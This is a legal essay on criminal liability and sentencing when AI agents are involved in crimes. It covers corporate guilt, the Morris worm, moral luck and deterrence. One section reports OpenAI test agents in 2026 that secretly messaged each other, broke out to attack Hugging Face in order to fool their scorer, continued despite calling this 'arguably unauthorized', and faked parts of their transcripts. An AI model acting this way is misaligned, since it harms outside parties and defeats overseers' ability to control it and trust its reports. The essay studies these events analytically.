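The immunity depends on official authorisation, which requires the authorities to be satisfied that the car can drive itself safely and legally. The Act's safety principles aim for at least the standard of a careful and competent human driver. A company, usually the manufacturer or the software developer, must also answer for how the car drives. It must be of good repute and have enough money. Regulators can fine it or withdraw the authorisation, and it commits an offence if it gives them false safety information.

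The user would have little reason to trust the car enough to stop watching if it had not been approved, and there might be nobody to answer for a death if the company were not responsible. The Act therefore moves responsibility from the user to someone better placed to prevent the harm, rather than excusing him because a machine made the decision.

Users of general-purpose agents have neither protection. No public authority tests whether such agents perform as well as a careful and competent clerk, and doing so would be hard because, unlike a self-driving car, an agent may be given almost any task. If a regulator approved a narrower product, such as a billing agent, and its maker were responsible for false claims, the clinic manager in Case B could reasonably leave the codes to it. She would still be at fault if it flagged a suspicious pattern and she ignored the request to step in.

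### The July 2026 intrusion

A company can also be the user, as OpenAI was when its agents broke into Hugging Face. It had developed and deployed the agents and set their task. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that the agents were taking a hacking test, in which each had to break into a piece of software and retrieve hidden data as proof. They ran with fewer safeguards than the company's public products. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, some of which were impossible.

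OpenAI agents that were meant to work in isolation found a way to leave each other messages, then got onto the internet and attacked Hugging Face over several days. METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems, investigated with help from the research group Redwood Research. Its *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 of the tens of thousands of agents OpenAI had launched used the message board, and about 700 of those 1,200 joined the attack. Their main aim seems to have been to learn how the automated scorer worked so that they could fool it. Some agents acknowledged in their logged reasoning that the attack fell outside the task. One called it "arguably unauthorized" and carried on. The attack gained them nothing because they had misjudged the scorer.

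The order was clear, since nobody would read a test of this kind as permission to attack another company. No outsider hijacked the agents, although they picked up goals from one another. The dispute is over whether OpenAI knew of the tendency or could not have foreseen the failure.

According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), an internal team saw an agent using the message board about a month before 27 June, and agents going online without permission. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, but the staff on call decided the evaluation could continue. In early July agents overloaded an internal service and caused an outage. The security team rebuilt the service, which happened to wipe the message board, and testing resumed. OpenAI also found that its training had sometimes rewarded agents for getting round restrictions. The company says the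 leaders who handled the July outage did not know about the message board or understand what the communication meant.

California's attorney general sued OpenAI on 16 November. The *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" on the grounds that OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight. The civil suit alleges unfair business practices and a public nuisance, and seeks court orders, the surrender of profits and $2,500 for each violation, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). An OpenAI spokesman told Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, that the state was singling the company out for a problem every major AI lab has identified.

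The state also alleges that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing but publicly disclosed only 27 incidents. Any losses of control that staff knew about before July would be strong evidence that they should have expected another. Incidents discovered only in the later investigation would be more relevant to the company's monitoring and candour. On the public evidence, the May sighting and the June alert are enough for a serious argument that OpenAI was negligent. Recklessness is harder to show, because it requires that somebody understood the risk and went ahead.

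METR's findings have limits. Its team spent six days at OpenAI, relied heavily on AI agents to read more than a thousand very long transcripts, and gave OpenAI the right to redact non-public information. METR also found that agents had faked small parts of about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, by disguising which commands they ran. So in a case like the shop owner's, a court that relies on an agent's log to decide whether a stranger hijacked the agent should prefer a copy the agent could not change.

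METR has since urged that investigators establish which safeguards were active and whether particular training runs reinforced the misbehaviour, according to The Decoder, a technology news site. A court would need both answers to separate a user's fault from a developer's, because an ordinary user can choose which safeguards to leave on but cannot know what the training rewarded.

### Finding a guilty employee

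US law holds a company criminally responsible for what its employees do within the scope of their jobs and for its benefit. English law does so when a senior manager commits the offence while acting within his authority. Slabe (2026), in *Make AI Companies Criminally Liable for Preventable Harm*, points out that both approaches require a human with a guilty mind, and that an AI agent is neither an employee nor a manager.

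In Case B, this ties the clinic's liability for fraud to the manager's. If she knew the bills were false and let them go out to raise the clinic's income, an American court could convict both her and the clinic. If she was only careless and nobody else knew, neither is guilty of fraud, however much the clinic earned.

OpenAI is a harder case because what its staff knew was scattered among teams. In *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987), a federal appeals court allowed a jury to combine what different employees knew and attribute it all to the bank. Other courts have been wary of establishing intent this way. Even the combined knowledge of OpenAI's staff may not be enough. They knew that agents had reached the internet and moved around the company's network, but nothing public shows that anyone knew the agents were inside Hugging Face until the company made the connection on 20 July,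 after the attack.

The nonprofit Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology sued OpenAI in September under California's computer crime statute, which also allows civil claims. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026) quotes the nonprofit's allegation that the company "knowingly and without permission" accessed Hugging Face's systems or caused the access. A separate state law bars OpenAI from arguing in its defense that the AI acted autonomously, but that does not prove what anyone at the company knew. OpenAI says the suit is "completely without merit". Hugging Face did not sue and worked with OpenAI to repair the damage.

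### New offences for companies

One remedy would be to treat the agent as an employee. Slabe describes a proposal by the law professor Mihailis Diamantis to count an AI's conduct as a company's if the company controls the AI and benefits from it. Courts would infer a guilty mind from patterns of harmful conduct. Slabe objects that such patterns may be hard to prove, and that the quality of a company's safeguards would not affect its guilt.

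Slabe would create an offence modelled on Britain's crime of failing to prevent fraud. The prosecution would have to prove that an AI system caused harm above a set threshold, and that the defendant had developed and deployed it, with internal use counting as deployment. The company would then be guilty unless it proved that it had taken reasonable precautions. He describes this as, in substance, a negligence offence with the burden of proof reversed. The reversal is practical because the company holds the evidence about its own safeguards. It is also easier to accept for a company, which cannot go to prison, than for a person.

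The offence would fit the July intrusion better than the hacking laws do. But Hugging Face said the agents had accessed five customer datasets and no other customer-facing systems, so the harm might not reach the threshold. The proposal is also very broad in one respect, because it requires harm but not an underlying crime, so it could cover an AI system that did something legal with bad results. But it would not cover the clinic in Case B, which deployed an agent but did not develop it.

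Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, proposed a blunter rule in September 2026, under which companies that own, control or distribute an AI product would be liable if it took part in a crime, according to CBS News' *Florida proposes fines, monitorship, and state suspension for AI companies*. It would target companies with "practical control" over matters such as design, training and safety settings. Penalties would include large fines, payments to victims, court-ordered monitoring and suspension of business in the state. Without a special session, legislators could not consider a bill before March 2027.

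The proposal grew out of a case with a human suspect. In April, Uthmeier's office opened a criminal investigation into OpenAI over ChatGPT's conversations with Phoenix Ikner, who is accused of killing two people at Florida State University in 2025. The Florida Attorney General's *Attorney General James Uthmeier Launches Criminal Investigation into OpenAI, ChatGPT* quotes him saying that if ChatGPT were a person, "it would be facing charges for murder". That comparison assumes the point in dispute, because a person who advised a gunman would be guilty only if he had the required mental state, and ChatGPT has none that the law recognises.

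It is unclear what mental state Florida would require of the company. The Capitolist's *Uthmeier Pushes Legislation on Corporate Liability for AI-Assisted Crimes* (2026) reports that Uthmeier's office did not release full legislative language. He told reporters that his office was looking at how aware executives were of the crimes and what they intended by their designs, according to WLRN's *Uthmeier wants penalties for corporations with AI chatbots that contribute to crimes* (2026). If the bill made awareness or intent part of the offence, it would punish fault. If it required only that a product contributed to a crime, it would convict careful companies along with careless ones, and give both less reason to spend money on precautions.

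### Punishing the AI when no human is at fault

Sometimes there may be no guilty human. In 2015 a Swiss art project called Random Darknet Shopper received $100 in bitcoin each week to buy things from an online marketplace. It bought Ecstasy and a Hungarian passport. The police seized the program and its purchases, then returned everything but the Ecstasy. *Punishing Artificial Intelligence* (Abbott and Sarch, 2019) imagines a less deliberate version, which buys supplies for student rooms and learns from other people's posts that drugs count as a necessity. If nobody could reasonably have foreseen this, nobody is to blame. The paper calls such cases "Hard AI Crimes" and asks whether the law should punish the AI itself.

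Their argument rests on a comparison with companies. A company can commit a crime through defective procedures even when nobody can trace the harm to one employee's wrongdoing, and an AI's behaviour may be just as hard to trace. Punishing an AI could mean censuring, deactivating or reprogramming it. This might deter future harm and would publicly condemn what happened to the victims.

The obvious objection to punishing an AI is that a machine has no guilty mind. Abbott and Sarch reply that courts already convict companies by attributing their employees' mental states to them, and that some offences require no mental state. They also think courts could develop a way to assess an AI's mental state directly. Another objection is that punishing an AI would hurt innocent people, such as an owner who loses a useful system. Abbott and Sarch answer that fining a company also hurts innocent shareholders.

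They nevertheless reject the idea. It would need radical changes to the law and could confuse people about what punishment is. It might also encourage claims that an entity that can be punished should have rights. They prefer modest changes to the criminal law for humans, together with wider civil liability.

Their conclusion is more convincing than the comparison with companies. A fine on a company reaches shareholders and managers, who can then run it differently. The only people behind an AI are those the law could regulate directly. Switching an AI off doesn't require a conviction either. OpenAI quarantined the model mainly responsible for the July intrusion without a trial.

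### Whether a company's guilt reduces the user's

If a company is guilty as well as the user, it may seem fair to divide the blame between them. The paper *Operational Agency* proposes that a court first examine the agent's goal-directedness as a proxy for intent, its predictions as a proxy for foresight, and its safety features as a proxy for the standard of care. The court would then graph how each person and system affected the outcome, and use the graph to divide culpability among developers, deployers and users.

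The graph could help a court identify who may be at fault. *Operational Agency* gives the example of a user who asks for a report on market trends. His agent creates other agents, which copy large amounts of protected material. A court could use the graph to trace who chose the goal, who allowed the agent to create others and who left out a check on copying. But the proxies describe the agent, and a criminal court has to establish what a person intended or foresaw.

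Dividing culpability is also a problem. The paper's five case studies come from tort, civil rights, constitutional law and antitrust. In many civil cases a court can divide the damages among the defendants, but courts don't divide punishment this way. Two men who rob a bank together don't each get half a robber's sentence, because each chose to rob it as fully as if he had acted alone. For compensation, however, federal law lets a judge either order each defendant who contributed to a victim's loss to repay all of it or divide the sum according to what each contributed.

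A company's guilt therefore does not normally reduce the user's; both are guilty. If the developer in Case A left out a safeguard that would have blocked false invoices, the man who ordered them is no less guilty of fraud, just as a shop's weak lock does not make a thief less guilty. A judge should resist the tendency Carro and Lagnado observed to blame a user less because a developer was also careless.

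The company's conduct can still reduce the user's culpability if it changed what he knew or could control. Suppose the billing agent's maker had assured the clinic manager that the agent complied with every insurer's rules. She would have had good reason to trust it, at least until the insurer's queries arrived. If the maker knew that the agent inflated bills and hid this from her, it would be more to blame and she would be less so. But a user who hides his purpose and works around several safeguards is more culpable, and his conduct helps the developer show that its precautions were reasonable.

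Before the Tempe crash, Uber had cut the number of people in each test car from two to one, which left Vasquez to watch an automated car by herself, with little to do for long periods. That is a reason to blame her somewhat less for losing concentration, though not for looking at her phone. It would be just as good a reason if prosecutors had also charged Uber and won a conviction.

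## Counting the harm the agent added

A judge sentencing the user has to decide how much harm to hold him responsible for, whether or not a company shares the guilt. People who want heavier sentences for users of AI agents argue that agents add to the harm, which can mean three things. The agent may have caused more harm in the case before the court, for instance by cheating forty firms when a man working by hand would have cheated four. It may have created a risk of more harm, even if that harm never happened. If police arrested the man in Case A on the first morning, one firm might have paid while nine thousand more invoices were still unsent. Or the agent may have enabled someone to commit a crime he could not have committed without it.

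Courts can measure the extra harm an agent causes, and existing sentencing rules already require them to. Extra risk is easier to miss. Enablement mostly affects how many people offend, and has much less bearing on how blameworthy each offender is.

### What agents have added so far

In the summer of 2025, a criminal used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to steal data from organisations and threaten to publish it. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2025) lists at least 17 targets, including healthcare providers, emergency services and government bodies, and some ransom demands exceeded $500,000. The agent chose which data to take and worked out how much to demand. The attacks took place within one month, according to OODA Loop, a security news site. The site quotes Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, who thinks one person can now do what used to require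 a team.

In November 2025, Anthropic reported that a group it believed to be working for the Chinese state had used the same tool against about thirty companies and government agencies. Anthropic estimated that the AI did 80 to 90 per cent of the work. Only a few of the intrusions succeeded, and the agent sometimes reported public information as secret.

That way of working has since spread. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers December 2025 to August 2026, reports it in every class of attacker examined, from state services to individuals working alone. One extortionist broke into a software provider and took data belonging to about 200 of its customers, with agents doing nearly all the work. Across these operations, people still set the targets and reviewed what the agents stole, so their intent is in little doubt. Anthropic chose the cases because they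 were notable and cautions that they are not typical. The report also covers only misuse that Anthropic detected on its own models.

Government agencies report a similar change. On 24 November 2026, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) described "a marked rise" since September in AI-assisted attacks (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). The agency found that agents work faster than human attackers, search more thoroughly and cost little to run in large numbers. JC Post's *FBI warning* (2026) reproduces an FBI alert from the same month about Artex, a free hacking agent. Criminals had used it against South Korean financial institutions and taken the personal information of about 67,000 people.

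On 5 December the FBI warned that Artex was one example of a broader shift towards largely automated attacks. These campaigns have reached several critical sectors around the world since at least October, according to the FBI's *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks Against US Government* (2026). The bureau announced no arrests or charges (Skinner, 2026, *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government*). The warnings are good evidence that such attacks are becoming more common, but they don't show how much worse an agent makes each one.

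The NCSC stressed that none of the weaknesses the attackers exploited were "new or novel", and that the agents' tools offered nothing a typical attacker could not already get. Ordinary security practice would have prevented nearly everything the NCSC had seen. But an agent can still cause harm that might not otherwise have happened, for example by finding in minutes a forgotten password that might have gone unnoticed for years. Judges already have ways to measure the theft of data or money when sentencing, so these familiar crimes are a weaker reason to write a new rule than a harm that no existing rule recognised would be.

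### Measured losses from fraud

The best-known figure on AI and fraud is INTERPOL's (2026) finding that AI-enhanced fraud is 4.5 times more profitable than traditional methods. Chainalysis, a firm that traces cryptocurrency payments, found almost the same ratio, so the two figures may share a source. According to The Next Web's *Crypto impersonation scams grew 1,400% as AI supercharged fraud*, Chainalysis found that scam operations with links to sellers of AI tools took an average of $3.2 million each, while others took $719,000. The AI-linked operations also generated 35.1 transfers a day, compared with 3.89 for the others.

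Nine times as many transfers brought in only four and a half times as much money. If the operations lasted about equally long, each transfer was about half as large. This suggests that AI mainly helped the scammers reach more people, which fits The Next Web's account. A romance scam used to need a trained person to keep up each conversation for weeks in the victim's language, which limited how many victims a gang could work on at once.

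These figures do not prove that AI caused the difference. According to Investment Executive, Chainalysis studied known scammers who had paid for AI tools with cryptocurrency. Large, well-run gangs are presumably more likely to buy such tools, and they would probably have earned more even without them.

The FBI began to count AI-related complaints separately in its report on 2025. It recorded 22,364 of them among about a million complaints, and they accounted for $893 million of the $20.877 billion in reported losses, according to PPC Land. The average loss was roughly $40,000 per complaint involving AI and $20,000 per complaint for the rest.

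Investment scams made up $632 million of the AI-related losses, according to iTnews' *AI-assisted fraud makes big debut in FBI's cybercrime stats*. That is about 71%, compared with about 41% of losses overall. If investment scams cost each victim more than most other frauds do, much of the gap may come from the kind of fraud, so the figures don't show that AI doubles the harm. They also cover all kinds of AI, and the FBI thinks they may be too low, presumably because many victims never learn that AI was involved.

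There is therefore good evidence that agents let one offender reach many more victims, but much less evidence on how far they increase the harm of an average crime, because none of these figures comes from comparing similar offenders with and without an agent.

### The comparison with guns

When Lisa Monaco compared AI to guns, she was arguing about danger as well as harm. In a February 2024 speech at Oxford, *Deputy Attorney General Lisa O. Monaco Delivers Remarks*, she promised that prosecutors would seek "stiffer sentences" for offences that the misuse of AI had made significantly more dangerous, and would ask for reforms if the existing sentencing enhancements fell short.

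In the same speech she argued that existing law is a firm foundation, since price fixing with AI "is still price fixing". She also cited Judge Frank Easterbrook's warning that the internet needed its own body of law no more than horses did. That view is compatible with longer sentences, because a legislature can change the penalty for fraud without changing its definition. But lawyers writing on JD Supra complained that she gave little guidance on how the longer sentences would work, and thought it unclear whether federal courts would agree to them.

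The federal gun statute 18 U.S.C. § 924(c) adds at least five years to the sentence of anyone who uses or carries a gun during a violent or drug-trafficking crime. The minimum rises to seven years if the person brandishes the gun and ten if it goes off.

The statute makes sense because a gun adds a risk of death to nearly any crime committed face to face. A robber who passes a note to a cashier and a robber who points a pistol at her may want the same $3,000, but with the pistol, someone may die if she panics or a customer intervenes. The amount stolen does not reflect that risk, which exists even if the robber never fires.

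How much danger an agent adds depends largely on the crime. It can add a great deal to crimes that used to be limited by the offender's own time, such as fraud, extortion, hacking or a campaign of harassment. It adds almost nothing when a plumber leaves cash jobs off his tax return or an engineer sells one secret to a competitor. Even in fraud, using an agent to write a single false invoice adds about as much danger as using a word processor.

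The extra harm is also usually of the same kind a person could do without an agent. The man in Case A cheats more firms, but he does not put their owners' lives at risk. An attack on a hospital's systems can kill patients, and the extortionist of 2025 went after healthcare providers and emergency services. But that danger comes from the choice of target, and someone who broke into the same hospital without AI would create it too.

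An agent is most like a gun when its user cannot stop it. An agent that copies itself to other machines, or moves from sending false invoices to blackmail while its user is asleep, is dangerous even if it happens to cause no harm. Starting one deserves a heavier sentence than starting an agent that stops after an hour, so a judge has good reason to ask how the user set the agent up. But this does not justify treating every use of an agent as aggravating.

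Monaco spoke only of offences that AI makes *significantly* more dangerous, which would exclude the plumber. But that limit gives up the main advantage of the gun statute, which is that a court doesn't have to measure the danger. In *Smith v. United States* (1993), the Supreme Court applied the statute to a man who had tried to trade his gun for cocaine. Even there, the majority could reason that a gun offered as payment can instantly become a weapon. An agent that tidies a fraudster's spreadsheet poses no similar danger. Once a court has to find that AI made a particular crime significantly more dangerous, it might as well measure the danger directly, whatever tool the offender used.

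### Counting the same harm twice

The main objection to a longer sentence for amplified harm is double counting, which means raising a sentence twice for the same feature of an offence. Larger losses and more victims already raise sentences for fraud.

Suppose a woman sells nonexistent concert tickets for $200 each, either by writing to people herself or by having an agent do it.

| | By hand | By agent | Does an ordinary sentence for fraud reflect it? |
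|---|---|---|---|
| People who paid | 10 | 1,000 | Yes, as the number of victims |
| Money lost | $2,000 | $200,000 | Yes, as the loss |
| People she tried to cheat who did not pay | 40 | 30,000 | Sometimes, as attempted or intended loss |
| People the scheme would have reached next | A few dozen | Hundreds of thousands | Often not |
| Her own working time | 50 hours | 2 hours | No |

The agent multiplied the number of victims and the loss by a hundred, and a judge who applies the ordinary rules will give the defendant a longer sentence for both. If the judge then adds a year because the agent "amplified the harm", that year punishes her a second time for the same 990 extra victims. A seller who cheated 1,000 people by hand over two years would not get the extra year, although he caused the same loss.

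A supporter of the extra year could argue that some of the additional harm goes unpunished because sentences do not rise in proportion to harm. Someone who steals a hundred times as much does not serve a hundred times as long. But this is true of every large fraud, so if it is a problem, the remedy is to make sentences rise more steeply with harm for all offenders.

A court can sometimes count two related facts without double counting. It can reasonably consider both the total loss and the number of victims, because a thousand people who lose $200 each suffer differently from one company that loses $200,000. An increase for using an agent would be justified in the same way if it captured something that the loss and the number of victims leave out.

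The 48 hours of work the ticket seller saved do not count as added harm, because saving them hurt no one and laziness is not an aggravating factor. There is a stronger case for counting the 30,000 people who ignored her messages, since she tried to cheat them too. A court that counts only actual losses will miss them. The people her agent had not yet reached are even easier to miss, and they matter most when police stop a scheme early.

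If the police arrest her on the first day, when the agent has cheated only ten people, the loss is $2,000, the same as it would have been by hand. But she had told the agent to keep going until nobody answered. She deserves a longer sentence than someone who set out to cheat ten people, because she intended a much larger fraud. The same increase would apply without AI, for example to a man who posts 30,000 letters and whom the police catch when the first ten cheques arrive. The agent matters mainly as a source of evidence, since its list of targets, its spending limit and any instruction about when to stop may show how large a fraud she intended.

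Harm that is hard to price can also go uncounted. Criminals in South Korea took the personal information of 67,000 people, who may not have lost any money but could face a risk of identity theft for years. Sentencing based on financial loss may understate that risk. The remedy is to count stolen personal data properly, whether an agent or a dishonest bank clerk took it, because the difference should not matter to the victims.

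### People who could not have offended before

The other criminals in Anthropic's 2025 report include someone who sold ransomware, software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays, for $400 to $1,200 a package. Without Claude, he apparently could not have built the parts that make ransomware work or fixed them when they failed. The same report describes North Korean workers who used Claude to get and keep remote jobs at large American companies, although they could not write basic code or communicate professionally in English. Their government had previously needed years to train each worker. In its November alert, the FBI also warned that Artex lets people with minimal technical expertise attack many targets at once.

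If AI agents lead more people to commit crimes, total harm will rise even if each offender does no more damage than before. But it is harder to explain why a newcomer deserves a longer sentence than an expert who commits the same crime.

Anthropic's 2026 report uses "uplift" to mean how much more harm an attacker caused with AI than he would have caused without it. Nearly all the harm is uplift for the beginner who sold ransomware, but hardly any is for an expert programmer who used Claude to save a few weeks. Uplift is a sensible measure for a company deciding which safeguards to build, but if judges based sentences on it, the expert would get less time than the beginner for selling the same ransomware to the same customers. Judges would also have to guess what each of them would have done without AI.

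The comparison with guns leads to the same result. A frail man may need a pistol to rob a shop that a boxer could rob with his fists. If both use a pistol, nobody would add years to the frail man's sentence for needing it more.

Going out of his way to acquire an ability to do harm does not make the beginner more culpable than the expert, who did the same, may have spent years on it, and could more easily have earned an honest living with what he learned. Enablement is a better argument about deterrence than about culpability. As with Bentham's argument about temptation, the state has more reason to discourage a crime once thousands more people can commit it. It can do so with longer sentences, but there are other ways to discourage crime. Anthropic, for example, closed the ransomware seller's account, which took away an ability he did not have on his own.

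### The Morris worm

In all these cases the offender wanted the harm, or at least the money that came from it. Sometimes a program spreads much further than the person who released it intended.

On 2 November 1988 Robert Morris, a graduate student at Cornell, released a worm, a program that copies itself from one computer to another. He wanted to demonstrate weaknesses in network security, and he designed the worm to use little computing power and attract no attention. Before copying itself onto a computer, the worm checked whether the computer already had a copy. Morris worried that system administrators would protect their computers by making them always answer "yes", so he programmed the worm to copy itself anyway on every seventh "yes".

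Morris had badly underestimated how often the worm would check computers for existing copies. Copies piled up until computers at universities, military sites and medical research centres slowed to a halt or crashed. By a common estimate, the worm infected about 6,000 machines, perhaps a tenth of the internet at the time. When Morris saw what was happening, he and a friend sent an anonymous message explaining how to kill the worm, but the network was so congested that it arrived too late. Dealing with the worm cost each site between $200 and more than $53,000.

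A jury convicted Robert Morris under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act in 1990. The offence carried up to five years in prison, but the judge gave him three years of probation, 400 hours of community service and a fine of $10,050. The statute required a loss of at least $1,000, but the appeals court confirmed in 1991 that only the unauthorised access had to be intentional, not the loss.

The sentence was lenient for disabling so much of the internet, but it is much easier to understand as punishment for a student who had broken into computers to prove a point. If the worm had spread as slowly as he planned, few people might have noticed it, and he might never have faced charges.

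### Whether people should answer for bad luck

Philosophers call this problem moral luck. In *Moral Luck* (1979), Thomas Nagel describes a lorry driver who neglects to have his brakes checked and then kills a child who runs into the road. Another driver is just as careless, but no child appears. People blame the first driver far more, although the only difference between the two is outside their control.

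Kadish argued in 1994 that punishing people more because harm happened to follow has no rational basis. On this view, Morris should get the sentence his choices deserved, however far the worm spread. The view can also lead to harsher punishment, since a user who told an agent to defraud everyone it could find would get a long sentence even if the agent crashed after its first victim.

The legal philosopher Michael Moore takes the opposite view. He thinks that someone who has killed a child is right to feel guiltier than someone who merely might have, and that punishment should reflect this. He adds that luck also affects whether a person meets temptation or has the character to resist it. If luck in results cancels blame, this luck should too, and then nobody would be to blame for anything. There is also a practical argument for his view, since a court can count the computers that crashed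 but can only estimate how many might have.

In *The Punishment that Leaves Something to Chance* (1989), David Lewis suggested how the usual practice of punishing successful attempts more than failed ones might be fair. Everyone who makes an attempt enters a lottery in which they get a longer sentence if the attempt succeeds. Two people who take the same risk with somebody else's life face the same risk of the longer sentence, so the law treats them equally even if only one of them receives it. Lewis was not sure that this justified the practice. But the idea is useful for AI agents, because holding someone to the result of a lottery is fair only if he had some idea of the stakes when he entered.

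The Supreme Court was stricter about a gun in *Dean v. United States* (2009). Dean was robbing a bank when his pistol went off by accident. Nobody was hurt, but the Court held that the ten-year minimum sentence still applied. It reasoned that the law often punishes people for the unintended consequences of their unlawful acts, and that anyone who takes a loaded gun to a robbery risks an accidental shot.

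That reasoning is persuasive where the danger is obvious, as it is with a loaded gun. The danger was less obvious in 1988, when hardly anyone had seen a program overwhelm a network. But Morris knew that his program would spread, and he had deliberately weakened the check that was supposed to limit it, so he was at least careless about the scale and arguably reckless. Someone who released a self-copying agent today would have a much weaker excuse, partly because of what happened to Morris.

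A sensible rule would hold a user responsible for the scale of harm he intended or knowingly risked, even if he could not have guessed its exact extent. Harm far beyond that should affect what he owes his victims more than how long he spends in prison. Moore would object that this gives too little weight to the people who suffered. But they would still receive compensation, and a longer prison term would punish the user for something he did not choose.

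This rule does not help the man in Case A. Suppose he expected to cheat about forty firms and the agent cheats a thousand. He wanted money from every firm that would pay and set no limit, so the larger number means only that his plan worked better than he expected. If he had instead told the agent to stop at ten and it had carried on to a thousand, he should repay all thousand firms, but the judge should sentence him for a fraud on about ten, unless he saw the total pass ten and left the agent running.

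## Deciding whether being hard to detect justifies a longer sentence

Besides harm, the Justice Department based its request for heavier sentences on AI's ability to help offenders delay or avoid detection. The man in Case A cheated a thousand firms, and a judge who counts them is considering what he did. Adding years because the police rarely catch people like him would instead base his sentence on the odds of catching others. The extra years might still be justified if they deter crime, or if hiding from the police is itself wrong. But the deterrence argument would apply to every user of a hard-to-trace agent, while the second argument would apply only to those who tried to hide.

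### The economic argument

In *Crime and punishment*, Becker (1968) treated the chance of conviction and the size of the penalty as things the public can choose, with spending on police and courts the main way to change the chance of conviction. An offender who weighs gains against risks cares about both, so the state can make up for a fall in one by raising the other.

Polinsky and Shavell (2008) give the standard formula in *Law, public enforcement of*, a survey of the research that followed. If an offence does harm H and the chance of having to pay a fine is p, the fine should be H/p. When a fraud costs its victims $10,000 and one fraudster in five has to pay, the fine should be $50,000. Each fraudster then pays $10,000 on average, which equals the harm he does, so he has no reason to commit the fraud unless he gains more than his victims lose. If using an AI agent halves his chance of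 paying, the fine must double to $100,000. Polinsky and Shavell trace the idea to Bentham, who wrote long before Becker.

The same arithmetic seems to work for prison. Suppose, for illustration, that fraud committed by hand leads to prison 20% of the time and the sentence is two years. The expected penalty is 0.20 × 2 = 0.4 years. If using an agent cuts the chance of prison to 10%, the expected penalty falls to 0.2 years, and the sentence must rise to 0.4 ÷ 0.10 = 4 years to bring the expected penalty back to 0.4. The argument is appealing because, without the increase, someone who used an agent would face half the expected penalty of someone who committed the same fraud by hand.

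The argument is consistent with the comparison test, since the lower chance of detection justifies the extra years. Someone who halved his risk of being caught another way, such as by moving his fraud to a county with no fraud squad, should also get four years.

Polinsky and Shavell do not extend the formula to prison, for which they say there is "no simple formula" even when the chance of punishment is fixed. A fine only moves money from one person to another. Prison costs the state money and takes years of the prisoner's life, so the losses from a longer term can exceed those from the crimes it prevents. They also do not think the state should always aim for full deterrence with fines, because catching people is expensive and at some point preventing a few more offences is not worth the expense.

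The formula also has no bearing on incapacitation. How long the state should hold a dangerous offender depends on the harm he would do if free, and that harm is the same however hard he was to catch.

### Distant years and lesser crimes

The calculation gives the fourth year in prison the same weight as the first, but people tend to care less about penalties that are further off. *Criminal Discount Factors and Deterrence* (2016) used reoffending after a mass pardon in Italy to estimate that offenders, on average, gave a penalty one year away about 74% of the weight they gave the same penalty now.

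On that estimate, counting the first year as one, a two-year sentence weighs 1 + 0.74 = 1.74. A four-year sentence weighs 1 + 0.74 + 0.55 + 0.41, or about 2.69. Doubling the term therefore makes it only about 55% more daunting. To double the weight of the two-year sentence, a judge would have to impose nearly eight years. No sentence could double the weight of a three-year term, which is about 2.29, because even an endless sentence weighs only 3.85.

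The average varies by age, education, nationality and type of crime, and someone who plans a fraud for months may well be more patient than someone who snatches a bag. But Polinsky and Shavell give another reason to expect diminishing returns: the first years in prison may be the worst. Those years bring the stigma of having been in prison at all. For example, an accountant who has lost her licence and her friends by the end of the second year has less to lose in the fourth.

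High penalties can also weaken marginal deterrence, which is the incentive to stop at a lesser crime. If kidnapping carried the same penalty as murder, a kidnapper would have no legal reason to leave his victim alive. Penalties therefore need to rise with harm, and a large increase for using an agent leaves less room for that. Suppose an offence has a five-year maximum, and a small fraud gets two years and a large one four. Doubling both sentences would give four years for the small fraud but only five for the large one, so the gap would shrink from two years to one. A user who had already incurred the increase by starting the agent would have little reason to stop it after it had defrauded ten firms.

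Iyengar (2008) looked for this effect in California's Three Strikes law in *I'd Rather Be Hanged for a Sheep Than a Lamb*. From 1994, anyone with two serious or violent felonies on their record faced at least 25 years to life for almost any further felony. Iyengar estimated that, among people facing a third strike, the law reduced offending by 28% but the probability of committing violent crimes rose by nine percentage points.

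Iyengar's method compared people who had committed the same crimes in a different order, on the premise that a burglary followed by a theft made two strikes while the reverse order made one. Roodman (2017) reread the statute in *Deterrence Is De Minimis* and concluded that both orders make one strike, because an ordinary theft never counts. If he is right, neither of Iyengar's results is reliable. Marginal deterrence remains logically plausible, but this study is not a sound basis for estimating its size.

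### What longer sentences have achieved

The formula also assumes that a longer sentence can make up for a lower chance of being caught. Nagin reviewed the evidence in *Deterrence* and concluded that the chance of being caught deters crime far better than the length of the sentence. One explanation is that people who are arrested can lose their job and their family's respect, whatever sentence follows. Tyler (2025) ranks certainty as the strongest deterrent, followed by speed and then severity. In England and Wales, the Sentencing Council's *Reconceptualising the effectiveness of sentencing* likewise finds no robust evidence that more severe sentences deter more.

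Nagin relies on five studies that he considers convincing. In one experiment, people who owed court fines were much more likely to pay when the alternative was a short but nearly certain stay in jail. A programme in Richmond, Virginia, sent felons caught with guns to federal court, where sentences were far longer, but this had no apparent effect on gun homicides. Two studies found that young people hardly changed their behaviour when they reached the age at which adult penalties apply. In the fifth study, arrest rates were about 20% lower among Californians with two strikes than among similar people with one. Nagin notes, however, that the cost of imprisoning people for 25 years or more probably far exceeded the benefit.

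Roodman obtained the data for that fifth study and found that the two groups were less alike than they seemed, because the people with two strikes had fewer earlier arrests. The effect was also largely confined to drug crimes, and it is hard to see why the threat of life in prison would discourage drug dealing but not burglary.

The most relevant studies concern sentencing enhancements, because an increase for using AI would be one. Enhancements also let researchers separate deterrence from the effect of keeping offenders in prison. If a new law raises a robber's sentence from five years to eight, he would have been in prison for the first five years anyway, so any immediate fall in robbery must come from deterrence.

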